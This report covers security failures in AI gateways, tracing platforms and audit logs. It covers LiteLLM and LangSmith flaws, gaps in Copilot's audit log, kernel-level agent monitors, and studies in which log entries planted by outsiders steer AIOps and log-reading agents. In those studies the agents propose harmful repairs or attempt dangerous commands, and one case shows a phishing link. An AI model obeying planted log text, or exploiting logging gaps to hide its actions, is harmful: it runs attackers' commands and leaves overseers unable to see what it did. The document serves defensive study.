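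Operators who waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided both malicious releases, since each was online for under three hours. But waiting also leaves known flaws unpatched, and attackers can quickly learn about those flaws from the fix.

Delaying updates can also leave ordinary bugs unfixed. FutureSearch made a habit of staying a release or two behind on LiteLLM, partly because of the March attack. It later deployed a version with a billing problem that LiteLLM had fixed three weeks earlier. FutureSearch's billing program found no cost data, logged this and exited normally. A reasonable policy would be to wait a day or two before installing ordinary releases, but to install urgent security fixes as soon as the announcement has been confirmed through a separate channel.

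### One gateway or many keys

A company that uses a gateway can see in one place which person or team made each request, what it cost and which tools the agent used. It can set a spending limit for each team and cut off one team's access without disturbing the others. If the teams hold provider keys directly, someone has to assemble this information from many accounts, and a theft like METR's is easier to miss.

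The gateway also changes how losses are distributed. Suppose a company has 20 teams, each with its own provider key, and each key has an independent 5% chance of leaking in a given year. The company would lose an average of one key a year, with a 64% chance of losing at least one. If it instead stored all 20 keys in a gateway with a 5% annual chance of a break-in, the average would still be one key a year, but the company would have a 95% chance of losing none and a 5% chance of losing all 20 at once.

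These numbers are invented, and the real comparison depends on how well the company runs its gateway. A central team can probably protect one server better than 20 teams can protect 20 keys, but a server with 20 keys attracts more skilled attackers. A malicious release of popular gateway software can also reach thousands of companies on the same morning.

A gateway can fail without an attack, cutting off every agent behind it from its models. In September 2026, one enterprise customer's LiteLLM servers repeatedly ran out of memory over three days, and thousands of requests failed. An earlier fault, in July, broke a cost-saving feature for some users. LiteLLM reports that the affected teams' daily spending rose two to three times, while every request still returned a correct answer.

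The gateway's central log and spending limits are probably worth the risk for a company with many teams and someone to maintain the gateway. A small company with one or two agents gains less from them and may be safer with a single restricted key and a spending limit set at the provider.

### Limiting the damage

A stolen key does less harm if it expires soon and grants little access. If LiteLLM's master key had expired after 30 days, it would have stopped working in June, more than three months before the attacker used it. A customer of an evaluation platform can create a separate key for that vendor, restrict it to the models needed for testing, and revoke it without interrupting anything else. After a breach like Braintrust's, the customer would then have only one limited key to replace, and any use of it outside a planned test would be suspicious.

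Spending caps work best when set at the provider, because a gateway's cap does not limit a thief who copies a provider key from the gateway's database and uses it to call the provider directly.

An update can also change how a gateway's spending caps apply. LiteLLM's *v1.95.0* reversed a change that had applied each user's personal budget to team keys. Suppose an employee with a personal limit of $100 uses the key of a team with a $5,000 budget. Before the update, her spending would have stopped at $100, but afterwards only the team's limits applied. An operator who relied on the personal limit would have needed to read the release notes to learn of the change.

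Customers can also keep their keys themselves. If a company runs its own evaluations and sends the vendor only the results, the vendor holds no provider key that could be stolen. If the company runs a gateway on its own machines, a break-in at the vendor does not directly expose the keys. The October release got around this protection by bringing malware into the customers' own systems. LiteLLM's warning to assume that credentials were stolen applied to machines connected to the internet. Malware on a gateway that could connect only to approved model providers would have had much more trouble sending stolen keys to an attacker.

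Redacting logs before storing them limits what a thief can find in them. LiteLLM's logging fault shows the weakness of removing known secrets from a full record, which is that programmers have to remember every way a secret can get in. A safer design starts with an empty record and adds only approved fields. LiteLLM *v1.98.0* adopted this approach for the metadata it sends to Langfuse, an observability platform. In one live measurement, the number of fields fell from 52 to 38. The agent's identifier was among the fields removed, so customers who had built filters or alerts on it had to change them.

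Redaction code also has bugs, as LangSmith's users discovered, and these can exhaust a server's memory as well as let secrets through. The memory failures in September came from a function that masks credentials. LiteLLM had begun applying it to the gateway's records of failed requests, and the way the function copied a record could roughly double its size with each retry. The customer's model provider was failing at the time, so the gateway kept retrying until its servers ran out of memory.

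## Flaws in a widely used tracing platform: LangSmith, 2025 and 2026

LangChain, which makes the agent toolkit with the approval step, also runs LangSmith, an observability platform where companies test AI applications and monitor them in use. Miggo Security's *Hack the AI Brain* reports that LangSmith handles nearly a billion events and tens of terabytes of data a day, enough for several pages of text per event on average. BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data* lists Microsoft, The Home Depot, DHL and Moody's among LangSmith's users.

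When an agent looks up a customer's order, the trace often contains the database query and the customer record it returned. Miggo Security says traces can also reveal source code and system prompts, the instructions that set how an AI application behaves. LangSmith lets customers mask inputs and outputs, but developers often keep the raw details for debugging. Someone who can read a company's traces can therefore see much of the data its agents have handled, without logging in to the company's databases.

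Four flaws in LangSmith became public between June 2025 and April 2026. Two were in the service, so LangChain could fix them for all its cloud customers at once. The other two were in the client library, which customers install in their own applications to record traces and send them to LangSmith, so each customer had to install the fix. Nobody has reported an intrusion through any of the four, although someone did break into Braintrust. Each flaw has a severity score out of 10 under CVSS, a standard rating method.

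### AgentSmith: a shared agent that could leak its users' data

LangSmith includes a public library called Prompt Hub, where people share prompts and ready-made agents. Sasi Levi and Gal Moyal of the security company Noma Security found that a shared agent could carry settings that sent its users' traffic through a stranger's server. According to The Hacker News, the flaw, which they named AgentSmith, could expose prompts, documents, images, voice recordings and API keys, and had a severity score of 8.8. Noma reported it to LangChain on 29 October 2024, and LangChain deployed a fix on 6 November. The flaw became public in June 2025.

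This was mainly a failure of confidentiality, but it also threatened integrity because the stranger's server sat between the user and the model. *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses* (Alger, 2025) reports that Noma's researchers showed such a server could impersonate the model. Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* suggests that altered replies could have led to fraud or wrong automated decisions. That inference is reasonable, but neither Noma nor LangChain found evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

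Someone who tried the shared agent once would have exposed that session and perhaps a key, while a company that cloned it into its own workspace could have leaked data indefinitely without noticing. LangChain's fix added a warning for users who try to clone an agent with custom server settings, and a permanent banner on those agents' description pages.

In a statement quoted by BeyondMachines, LangChain said the flaw "was limited to a specific feature", the public sharing of prompts, and did not affect private agents or the core platform. It said only people who chose to use a malicious public prompt were at risk, "representing a small subset of our user base". This fits Noma's account, but LangChain gave no number. The share of users is also an imperfect measure of the possible harm, because one developer who tried a malicious agent could have exposed a whole organisation's key. Thomas Richards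 of the security company Black Duck told Alger that anyone who had used a malicious server of this kind should replace their keys and check their logs.

Warnings also help only when a person sees them, and a program can load a prompt automatically without anyone seeing the banner on the prompt's web page. In May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-45134* (2026) described a related flaw in the client library, which fetched prompts published by strangers and did not distinguish them from a company's own.

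### Account takeover

Miggo Security found a more direct way to reach a company's traces. LangSmith Studio, an interface for developers, did not check whether it was sending a user's login token to a server the user trusted. An attacker who tricked a logged-in user into visiting a malicious page could have obtained the token and acted as that user. CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-25750. Its entry, *LangSmith Studio has URL Parameter Injection Vulnerability that Enables Token Theft* (2026), gives it a severity score of 8.5 out of 10.

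Miggo Security reported the flaw on 1 December 2025. Miggo gives both 15 and 20 December as the date of the cloud fix, so LangChain took between two and three weeks to deploy it. The repaired version sends a user's credentials only to servers the user has approved.

A stolen token worked for only five minutes, although an attacker could try to trick the same person again. The limit would have hampered someone browsing traces by hand, but software could have copied a lot in that time.

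The flaw exposed every cloud customer until LangChain fixed it for all of them at once. Customers who ran LangSmith on their own machines stayed exposed until they upgraded, and the CVE entry lists no workaround. LangChain released the patch for these customers on 20 December 2025 and published an advisory on 7 January 2026. The CVE entry followed on 4 March, so an administrator who relied on the CVE catalogue for news of flaws would have learned of this one 74 days after the patch came out.

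LangChain reported in its January advisory that it had found no evidence of exploitation. In March the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded exploitation as "none" in the CVE entry. LangChain could check its own cloud service for misuse, but it would have had less information about servers that customers ran themselves.

### What an account thief could have changed

CVE rates the potential effects on both confidentiality and integrity as high. Miggo Security found that an attacker could take over a user's session, and CVE confirms that the attacker could then do anything the user had permission to do. Miggo's examples include reading traces, changing settings and deleting projects. Miggo does not report altering a real customer's records, so the consequences below are inferences from those permissions.

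Deleting a project could remove the record of an agent's work when someone needed to investigate it. The CVE record lists the effect on availability as none, presumably because LangSmith would have kept running. CVSS has no rating for the completeness of records, which is what a reviewer would have lost.

A thief might also have been able to change how a company's agents behave, because some applications load their prompts from LangSmith. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2555* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, covers the prompt-loading flaw from May. It warns that an intruder using a compromised account in an organisation could plant a malicious prompt for its applications to load, which could then redirect their traffic to a server the intruder controls.

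An account takeover could have had the same result, but only if the victim had permission to edit prompts and the company's live applications fetched those prompts from LangSmith. In that case, an attacker could have used the monitoring tool to control the company's agents.

More speculatively, a thief with permission to edit test results could have made a poor agent look ready for release. The edits would probably have appeared under the victim's name.

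Companies can reduce these risks by giving most reviewers read-only accounts and by keeping a second copy of important traces under a different login. Read-only accounts don't keep traces secret, however, since a thief who gets into one can still read everything its owner can.

### Traces sent to the wrong place

Traces can also leak on their way to LangSmith. In CVE-2026-25528, the client library let outside requests specify where to send copies of a trace. An outsider could have used this to make a company's application send them the prompts, the model's replies and other details of a run, according to OSV's *LangSmith Client SDK Affected by Server-Side Request Forgery via Tracing Header Injection* (2026). The flaw affected only applications that accepted tracing information from untrusted requests.

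It is less clear who found this flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2026-25528* (2026), a copy of the official record, lists the discovery as "UNKNOWN". dbugs' *Angus-Langchain*, a page in another vulnerability database, credits a researcher with that username, which suggests someone at LangChain found it. The public records give no date for the original report. LangChain published its advisory on 9 February 2026, and the flaw is fixed in version 0.6.3 of the Python library and version 0.4.6 of the JavaScript one. These versions keep only approved fields from the incoming instructions and discard any destination or credential.

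The flaw compromised only confidentiality, and a reviewer would probably have noticed nothing. The library sent data to every listed destination, so LangSmith would presumably still have received its usual copy and displayed a normal trace. Signs of the leak would have been in the customer's network logs, if it kept them. The advisory mentions no exploitation, but this is less reassuring than LangChain's finding about account takeover, because the extra copies would have gone from customers' servers to the attacker's without passing through LangChain.

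OSV's *CVE-2026-25528* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 5.8 and rates its effect on confidentiality as low. That rating seems too low for an application that handles medical or financial questions, where a single trace might contain a person's whole case. The account takeover flaw's score of 8.5 comes from a newer version of CVSS, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. A company deciding which flaw to fix first should consider what its traces contain as well as the scores.

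In June 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-f4xh-w4cj-qxq8* (2026) reported another flaw in the same tracing component. Someone with permission to read a company's traces could have obtained files from the servers the company was monitoring. GitLab's examples of such a person are a contractor and a low-privilege member of the workspace. The flaw scored 7.7, and LangChain fixed it in version 0.8.18.

### Text that redaction missed

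Companies can set the client library to hide a model's outputs before it sends traces to LangSmith. Until April 2026, this setting did not fully work for applications that stream replies, showing the text piece by piece as the model produces it. The library removed the finished reply from the trace but left the separate record of the streamed pieces. OSV's *CVE-2026-41182* (2026) gives this flaw a score of 5.3.

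GitLab's *CVE-2026-41182* (2026) dates the advisory to 16 April, and the official record followed on 23 April. Neither entry identifies the person who found the flaw or gives the date LangChain learned of it. LangChain fixed the flaw in version 0.7.31 of the Python library and version 0.5.19 of the JavaScript library. OSV lists all earlier versions as affected.

This flaw was again a failure of confidentiality, but part of the harm did not depend on anyone exploiting it. In normal use, the library stored text that customers had asked it to hide. OSV reports no case of an outsider reading that text.

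### One streamed reply, as three parties would see it

Suppose a health insurer uses an agent to answer questions about claims. The agent streams its replies so that customers don't have to wait. The insurer has set the client library to hide inputs and outputs because its reviewers and its vendor don't need to see medical details. The agent then writes to a customer, "We refused your claim for antidepressants because your policy began in March."

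With an affected version of the library, LangSmith would store something like this:

| Part of the trace | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Model, start time and duration | The real values |
| Input | Hidden |
| Final output | Hidden |
| Streamed pieces | The whole reply, in order, a word or part of a word at a time |

A reviewer who opened the trace would see that the input and output were hidden, as if redaction had worked. She might find the pieces in the rest of the record, but she would have little reason to look there. She also could not check whether March was the right date or whether the refusal was correct. The insurer would have given up part of its ability to supervise the agent without getting the privacy it wanted.

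If the insurer used LangSmith's cloud service, LangChain would hold the full reply, including the customer's medical details, even if the insurer had promised its customers that no outside company would receive them. If the insurer ran LangSmith on its own machines, LangChain would not receive the reply, but it would still be in a trace store that the insurer believed held no medical details. Employees allowed to read traces but not claims might be able to find it there.

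An intruder who took over a reviewer's account could read the streamed pieces and put the sentence back together. The two flaws overlapped, since the account takeover remained possible in the cloud service until December 2025 and the redaction flaw lasted until April 2026. There is no evidence that anyone used them together. But the insurer might have wrongly judged a stolen reviewer account to be a minor risk because it believed the traces contained nothing private.

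As with LiteLLM's logging fault, upgrading would not remove text already stored. If the insurer upgraded on 23 April and kept traces for 90 days, the last exposed replies would remain until late July unless someone deleted them sooner. The insurer would also need to find any copies it had exported to other systems, such as test sets built from real conversations.

The insurer could have caught the problem by having the agent stream a reply containing an invented name, then searching the complete stored record for that name instead of relying on what the dashboard displayed. The test would be worth repeating after each update and for each way the application can produce text, since a check of non-streamed replies would have passed.

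Miggo Security rightly recommends that companies remove sensitive data before it reaches a monitoring platform. The client library already redacted data at that stage, but it missed the streamed text because it cleaned only the input and output fields. If it had kept only approved fields, as LiteLLM does with some of its metadata, the streamed text would not have reached LangSmith unless a programmer had approved it.

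## Records with gaps: Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log and what traces miss

Because of a redaction flaw, LangSmith kept text in records that customers had asked it to remove. In 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log had the opposite problem and sometimes omitted files that Copilot had used.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search and summarise a company's emails and documents. Each time an employee uses it, Microsoft adds an entry to the company's audit log. According to Microsoft's documentation, the entry records the user, the time, the application and every file or other resource that Copilot accessed to produce its answer. It contains identifiers for the prompt and the reply, but not their text. The list of files is therefore the log's main evidence of what an employee learned through Copilot.

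### The missing file names

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, was using Copilot to generate log entries for a product his company was developing. He noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log recording that it had opened the file. Korman reports in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that a user could also cause this gap deliberately. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential documents this way without leaving a record of which ones. Korman found the gap by accident, so other users had probably caused it without knowing.

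Korman called the log empty, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an entry that lacked the file's name. The log most likely showed that someone had used Copilot, but not what Copilot had read.

Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft immediately. Microsoft began trying to reproduce it on 7 July, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although nobody had told Korman a fix was under way. On 2 August Microsoft told him the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish the next day. Office 365 for IT Pros then ran its own test and found that the audit log listed the files correctly.

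Microsoft may have had a much earlier warning. Schwartz (2024), in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, reported on a talk at the Black Hat security conference in which Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, said attackers could use Copilot to take data without producing logs. Korman later learned of this talk and wrote that Bargury had found and disclosed the same flaw. If so, the flaw remained for at least a year after a public warning. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, attackers had probably picked up the technique by then.

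### Microsoft's decision not to tell customers

Microsoft rated the flaw "important", which is below "critical". On 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers, and it did not give the flaw a CVE entry.

Microsoft first said that flaws get CVE entries only when customers have to do something to protect themselves. This contradicted *Toward greater transparency* (2024), in which Microsoft promised entries for critical flaws in cloud services even when customers need to do nothing. When Korman pointed this out, Microsoft replied that the flaw was not critical. Korman accepts that this reply fits the policy, but he disagrees with the policy.

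The CVE programme's rules, which Microsoft quoted when it announced the policy, recommend an entry if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the supplier has to act or assess a risk. Korman argues that the second condition should have applied here, and he seems to be right. Microsoft could repair Copilot without its customers' help, but only a customer could know whether it had relied on the log in, say, a disciplinary case in June. A fix normally ends a customer's exposure to a flaw, but people may go on using the old records from a faulty log for years.

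### Why a missing entry is hard to notice

An investigator can compare an altered entry with a backup or another log, but a missing entry leaves nothing to compare. A tamper-evident log would not have helped Copilot's customers, because nobody changed the entries after Microsoft's software wrote them.

Suppose a company's merger plan leaks, and an investigator searches the log for everyone who opened it. She finds three names. A fourth employee read the plan through Copilot, but the log entry for that conversation lists no file. The three results are correct, and nothing about them suggests that a fourth is missing. The investigator could look for Copilot entries that list no file, but many of those would be from questions Copilot can answer without opening one. If the company relies on the three names, it might discipline the wrong person, or assure the other party to the merger that only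 three employees had seen the plan.

Companies that must record who reads personal data face a similar problem. Korman gives the example of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which some Microsoft customers use the audit log to help satisfy. Office 365 for IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave's point that files Copilot consulted for a user may be relevant evidence in a lawsuit, so the other side could demand them. A company with gaps in its log might unknowingly fail to hand over a document.

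The investigator might be able to recover some of the missing information from Microsoft's separate compliance records of Copilot conversations, which Office 365 for IT Pros found include the full reply. If a reply from June summarises the merger plan, it shows that Copilot read the plan for that employee. But she would have no reason to look there unless she knew the audit log was unreliable, and Microsoft had decided not to tell her.

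Logs can partly address this problem by marking missing data explicitly. Mishra and Sharad designed a gateway that marks a log entry "unknown" when a tool call arrives without its job's identifier, where most logs would leave a blank. A reader can then distinguish an action that nobody delegated from one with missing data. An audit log could likewise distinguish "no files used" from "files not recorded", but only if the logging software can detect that something is missing.

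### Finding gaps by testing

Researchers soon found a second gap in Microsoft's logs, in Copilot Studio, a product for building agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) describes how they created a test agent in August 2025, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's list of the actions it should contain. The log didn't record when they shared the agent with other employees, published a new version, or changed its login requirement or conversation logging. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have exposed its data to anonymous outsiders without leaving a record of the change or of the conversations that followed.

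Microsoft rated this flaw "important" as well. It fixed the logging by 5 October, and Datadog confirmed that all four kinds of change now appeared in the log. When Datadog tested again in November, changes to the login requirement and to conversation logging were no longer recorded reliably. Those are probably the two changes an intruder would most want to hide. Microsoft planned another fix for January 2026, but the entries still appeared only some of the time. In March it told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

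Any company can run a test like Datadog's with a short list of harmless actions. It should repeat the test, because a log with an intermittent fault can pass once. If a log drops one entry in five at random, testing an action once has an 80% chance of missing the fault, while testing it ten times has an 11% chance.

### What application traces and system records contain

Bugs caused the gaps in Copilot's audit log, but application traces are incomplete even when they work as designed, because they contain only what the agent's software records. If an agent runs a script, the trace may show the tool call and its result, but not the files the script opened or the other programs it started.

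Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Agent-Warden* by recording the same task in two ways. An agent started a script that wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine later read the file. Langfuse's application trace showed what happened inside the agent's application but not the later events. The researchers' own monitor, which ran in the kernel (the core of the operating system), reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each of four set-ups. It slowed a separate stress test by 0.2% to 3.5%. Cui and colleagues note that Langfuse can follow other programs if developers set them up to report to it. They designed the task to produce a known chain of events, so the perfect score shows that the monitor is consistent but does not show how much it would catch in ordinary use.

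The kernel handles every program start, file access and network connection, so a monitor there can record these actions without the agent's cooperation. But it does not record their purpose. In an example from *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), someone asks an agent to tidy up code, but hidden text on a web page leads it to insert a back door. The application trace shows that a script ran successfully, and the system record shows a process writing to a file. Neither is enough to show that the agent has departed from its task.

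### AgentSight

AgentSight joins a record of the agent's prompts and the model's replies with a record of what the agent and any programs it starts do on the machine. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, and copies the prompts and replies at the point where the machine encrypts or decrypts them.

AgentSight then links actions to replies using three clues. The process that acted should descend from the agent, the action should come within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and names or commands in the reply should reappear in the action. A second language model then checks whether the actions in the joined record fit the task.

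Zheng and colleagues tried this on three cases. In the first, a hidden instruction led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model gave the record a high attack score because the actions did not fit the agent's stated goal. In the second case, an agent kept repeating a failed web search, and the second model identified the loop. In the third, the records showed six coding agents delaying one another by competing for the same files. The results are encouraging, but three cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, and Zheng and colleagues did not report how often the second model raises false alarms.

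### AgentLoupe

AgentSight's clues fail when an action happens much later or in a program that the agent did not start. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead attaches a label to each exchange with the model. The label passes from the agent's process to any process it starts and any file it writes. Any program that later opens that file, even days later, also receives the label. The label therefore links an action to an exchange without relying on timing or on which program started which.

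Labels could spread until almost everything on the machine appeared connected to the agent. To limit this, AgentLoupe gives each new prompt a fresh label and stores a reference to the old one.

Bao and colleagues tested two attacks. In one, an agent scheduled a job that later gave an outsider control of the machine. In the other, an agent left a malicious instruction in a file, and a separate session read and followed it. AgentLoupe traced both back to the original exchange, and its second model gave both the top threat level, with confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would have missed these links, but they did not report running it on the two attacks. They acknowledge that they have not measured how often AgentLoupe adds false links or misses real ones.

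Both teams measured how much longer Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took to finish three kinds of task:

| Task | AgentSight, tested by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The teams used different machines and ran each task only three or five times, so small differences mean little. With labelling switched off, for example, compilation appeared to run 0.1% faster under AgentLoupe than with no monitoring. A slowdown of 8% would be acceptable for most office work. The percentages do not include the second model's fees, and Zheng and colleagues describe the cost and delay of that model's analysis as a key challenge.

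### A job that runs an hour later

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent at 14:00 to back up the company's customer files. The agent writes a script, schedules it for 15:00 and finishes. At 15:00 the operating system's scheduler starts the script, which copies the files to a server outside the company.

| Event | Application trace | System records | AgentSight | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
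| 14:00: the manager asks for a backup | Her request | No request text | Her request | Her request, with a label |
| 14:00: the agent writes and schedules the script | The tool call, if the agent's software reports it | The process and the files it wrote | Both, linked to the request | Both, with the same label |
| 15:00: the scheduler starts the script | Nothing | A process that the scheduler started | Nothing, because the agent did not start it | The process, with the label from the script file |
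| 15:00: the script contacts the outside server | Nothing | The connection | Nothing | The connection, with the same label |

A reviewer who read only the trace would see a manager ask for a backup and an agent arrange one. The system records would show customer files leaving the company, apparently because of the scheduler. Some system monitors could trace the script file back to the agent's process, but not to the manager's request. Even if AgentSight recorded the 15:00 events, the delay would be 7,200 times its longest time window. With AgentLoupe, the reviewer could trace the suspicious connection back to the request.

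### What joined records still leave out

The reviewer would still not know whether the manager wanted the files sent to that server. The manager might have assumed that any backup would stay inside the company, or might have agreed on the server with a colleague by phone. The agent's written reasoning might help, but it may not reflect why the agent actually chose that server. The second model can only give an opinion based on the same record.

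A link also does not prove that the agent influenced a program. If a virus scanner opens the backup script, the label can pass to the scanner, which the agent did not influence. Cui and colleagues deliberately link too much so that their monitor does not lose track of short-lived programs. Their monitor also misses some of the ways programs exchange data, and it loses its labels when the machine restarts. All three systems depend on an uncompromised kernel, so an intruder who controlled the kernel could falsify the records.

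Joined records also create a confidentiality risk. AgentSight and AgentLoupe store readable copies of messages that the agent encrypted, alongside a list of what it did on the machine. A thief would learn more from that store than from an ordinary trace.

These tools also work only on machines the company controls, so they could not have filled the gaps in the log for Copilot, which runs on Microsoft's servers. Customers of hosted products depend on the vendor's records, and vendors document some of the gaps in them. OpenAI said its Atlas browser did not yet provide audit logs. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced full session transcripts for two of its agent products, but the trial version excluded Claude Code on the web and sessions run through other companies' clouds. Anthropic also advises customers to turn recording on before employees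 get access, because nobody can add earlier activity to the record later.

Sometimes the record is complete but the reviewer cannot see all of it. *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) covers cases where Microsoft's viewer shows that someone used an AI tool but not what they typed. The company may never have stored the text, or the reviewer may lack permission to read it. Bertram recommends sending a harmless test prompt and checking the recording settings and the reviewer's permissions in turn.

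## False entries in monitoring data read by AI assistants

AgentSight and AgentLoupe both use a second language model to judge the records they collect. Many companies now use AI assistants in a similar way on ordinary server logs, either to summarise them for an engineer or to diagnose and repair a fault. If the engineer oversees the system by reading the summary instead of the log, a false statement in the summary can mislead her even if the log is complete and unaltered.

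Outsiders write part of almost every log. When a visitor mistypes a username, the server often records the failed login and what the visitor typed. It may also record the requested address and the browser's name, both sent by the visitor's machine. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that a cloud provider should record such text faithfully, but that doing so passes an outsider's words on to every later reader of the log.

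Intruders have long forged log entries to hide their tracks or confuse investigators. If an intruder enters repair advice as a username, an engineer reading the log would probably dismiss it as junk, and a conventional program would store it as a name. A language model, however, receives the username and the text the server generated as one continuous input, so it may treat the advice as evidence about the fault or as an instruction.

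### Repair agents given false telemetry

AIOps, short for AI for IT operations, is the use of AI to run computer systems. AIOps agents read telemetry (logs, traces and performance measurements) to find the cause of a fault and propose a repair. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) names Cisco as one company that has deployed such an assistant, and notes that some of these tools apply fixes automatically.

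In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider could steer these agents by planting false telemetry. In the paper's first version, the attack succeeded in 89.2% of 120 trials across two applications. The figures below come from the later conference version, which adds a third application.

The applications were a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system, all built for testing. The researchers tested two agent designs, each with both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The agents could read telemetry, run commands and submit a diagnosis with a repair. The simulated attacker had no login and no inside knowledge, and could only use the application's public interface.

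The attacker wanted one of three harmful repairs: installing software from a source the attacker controlled, going back to a version with a known security flaw, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations of application, agent, model and repair five times, for 180 trials. The applications had no fault before the attack, so none of these repairs could have been useful.

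The agents proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of trials. Another model judged whether each proposed repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

The attack succeeded 97% of the time on the social network, 92% on the shop and 82% on the hotel system. The hotel system was harder to attack because the only outside text it recorded was web addresses, a format that garbled the planted text. The attack succeeded less often against GPT-4.1 (84%) than against GPT-4o (96%). It also worked in 11 of 15 trials in which agents inspected a system on a schedule instead of waiting for an alert. Those trials used the agent and model that were hardest to fool.

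False entries that looked like a plausible diagnosis succeeded, while crude orders to abandon the task failed. Detection software caught few or none of the false diagnoses.

### Results with newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models, and a better model might ignore planted text. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026 with 32 planted entries in cloud logs and similar records. Each model was given each entry five times, for 160 trials per model under each set of instructions. The test software intercepted every command, so none ran.

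The table gives the share of trials in which the model tried to carry out the planted command exactly as written.

| Model | Allowed to fix problems | Told only to report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
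| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Developers have released stronger models since then, so the wide range of rates is more informative than any single rate. A company that changes the model behind its log assistant may greatly change its exposure to false entries without noticing.

Models sometimes recognised an attack but still tried to run a dangerous command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the planted text in 115 of 160 trials and never tried to run the planted command, but in 31 trials it tried to run another command that Shah's software classed as dangerous. It tried no dangerous commands in 50 trials with harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 attempted dangerous commands about as often with harmless logs (18%) as with logs containing planted text (15.6%). Shah did not validate the rules that classed commands as dangerous, so these counts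 are rougher than those in the table.

Google's commercial filter flagged none of the 32 entries, and Microsoft's flagged one. Shah reported the result to Google, which replied that its reward programme does not cover failures of its safety filters, however serious.

### The phishing link in Gemini Cloud Assist

Google's Gemini Cloud Assist explains log entries to customers of Google's cloud service. Researchers at the security company Tenable noticed that it read raw log entries, so they tested how it handled text from an outsider. They planted an entry in a mock victim's logs and asked the assistant to explain it. According to Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025), the summary included the attacker's message and a link to a phishing page designed to collect passwords.

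An engineer reading that summary could have believed that Google's assistant had examined her logs and was sending her to a genuine page, and she might have entered her cloud password there. The interface showed the original text only if she expanded a section of additional details. Anyone who could send a request to one of the customer's public services could have planted such an entry, even without an account.

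Tenable also warned that the assistant could look up a customer's cloud resources and security settings, so a planted entry might have led it to put that information into a link. Tenable said this should be possible but did not report doing it.

Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024, and Google said on 5 March 2025 that it had fixed it. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) rates the risk as medium and says Google fixed the flaw by removing clickable links from log summaries. Summaries now show the full address as plain text instead of hiding it behind innocent-looking link text.

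This removes the easiest way to deceive the reader and would work however the planted text is worded. It doesn't stop the assistant from repeating a stranger's false explanation of a fault, because the explanation needs no link.

### Cases from 2026

OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, confirmed a similar weakness in February 2026. Earlier versions copied details supplied by an outside connection into the log without cleaning them. *OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk* (Underhill, 2026) quotes OpenClaw's advisory, which describes the effect as limited if "you do not feed logs into an LLM or other automation". The danger could therefore vary with how each company uses its logs. OpenClaw fixed the flaw by cleaning and shortening the text before recording it, according to PointGuard AI's *OpenClaw Log Poisoning Enables Indirect Prompt Injection Risk*.

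In April 2026, Noma Security reported that malicious text in a log could make the AI assistant in Grafana, a program for viewing monitoring data, display an image in a way that sent company data to an outsider's server. Noma and Grafana Labs disagree about how easily anyone could have exploited this flaw. Noma said the user would not have to do anything unusual. Grafana Labs patched a fault in how it displayed images, but said a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the malicious text, even after the assistant had warned the user about it. SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* gives both accounts and reports that Grafana Labs found no evidence of exploitation.

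Error reports can carry false text too. Sentry collects reports of software crashes, and programmers increasingly let AI coding agents read them. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* says the security company Tenet found that an outsider could submit a false report containing what looked like Sentry's own repair guidance. Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June 2026. VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* says Sentry acknowledged it and added a filter for one specific piece of text. The filter blocks a known example but doesn't fix the general weakness.

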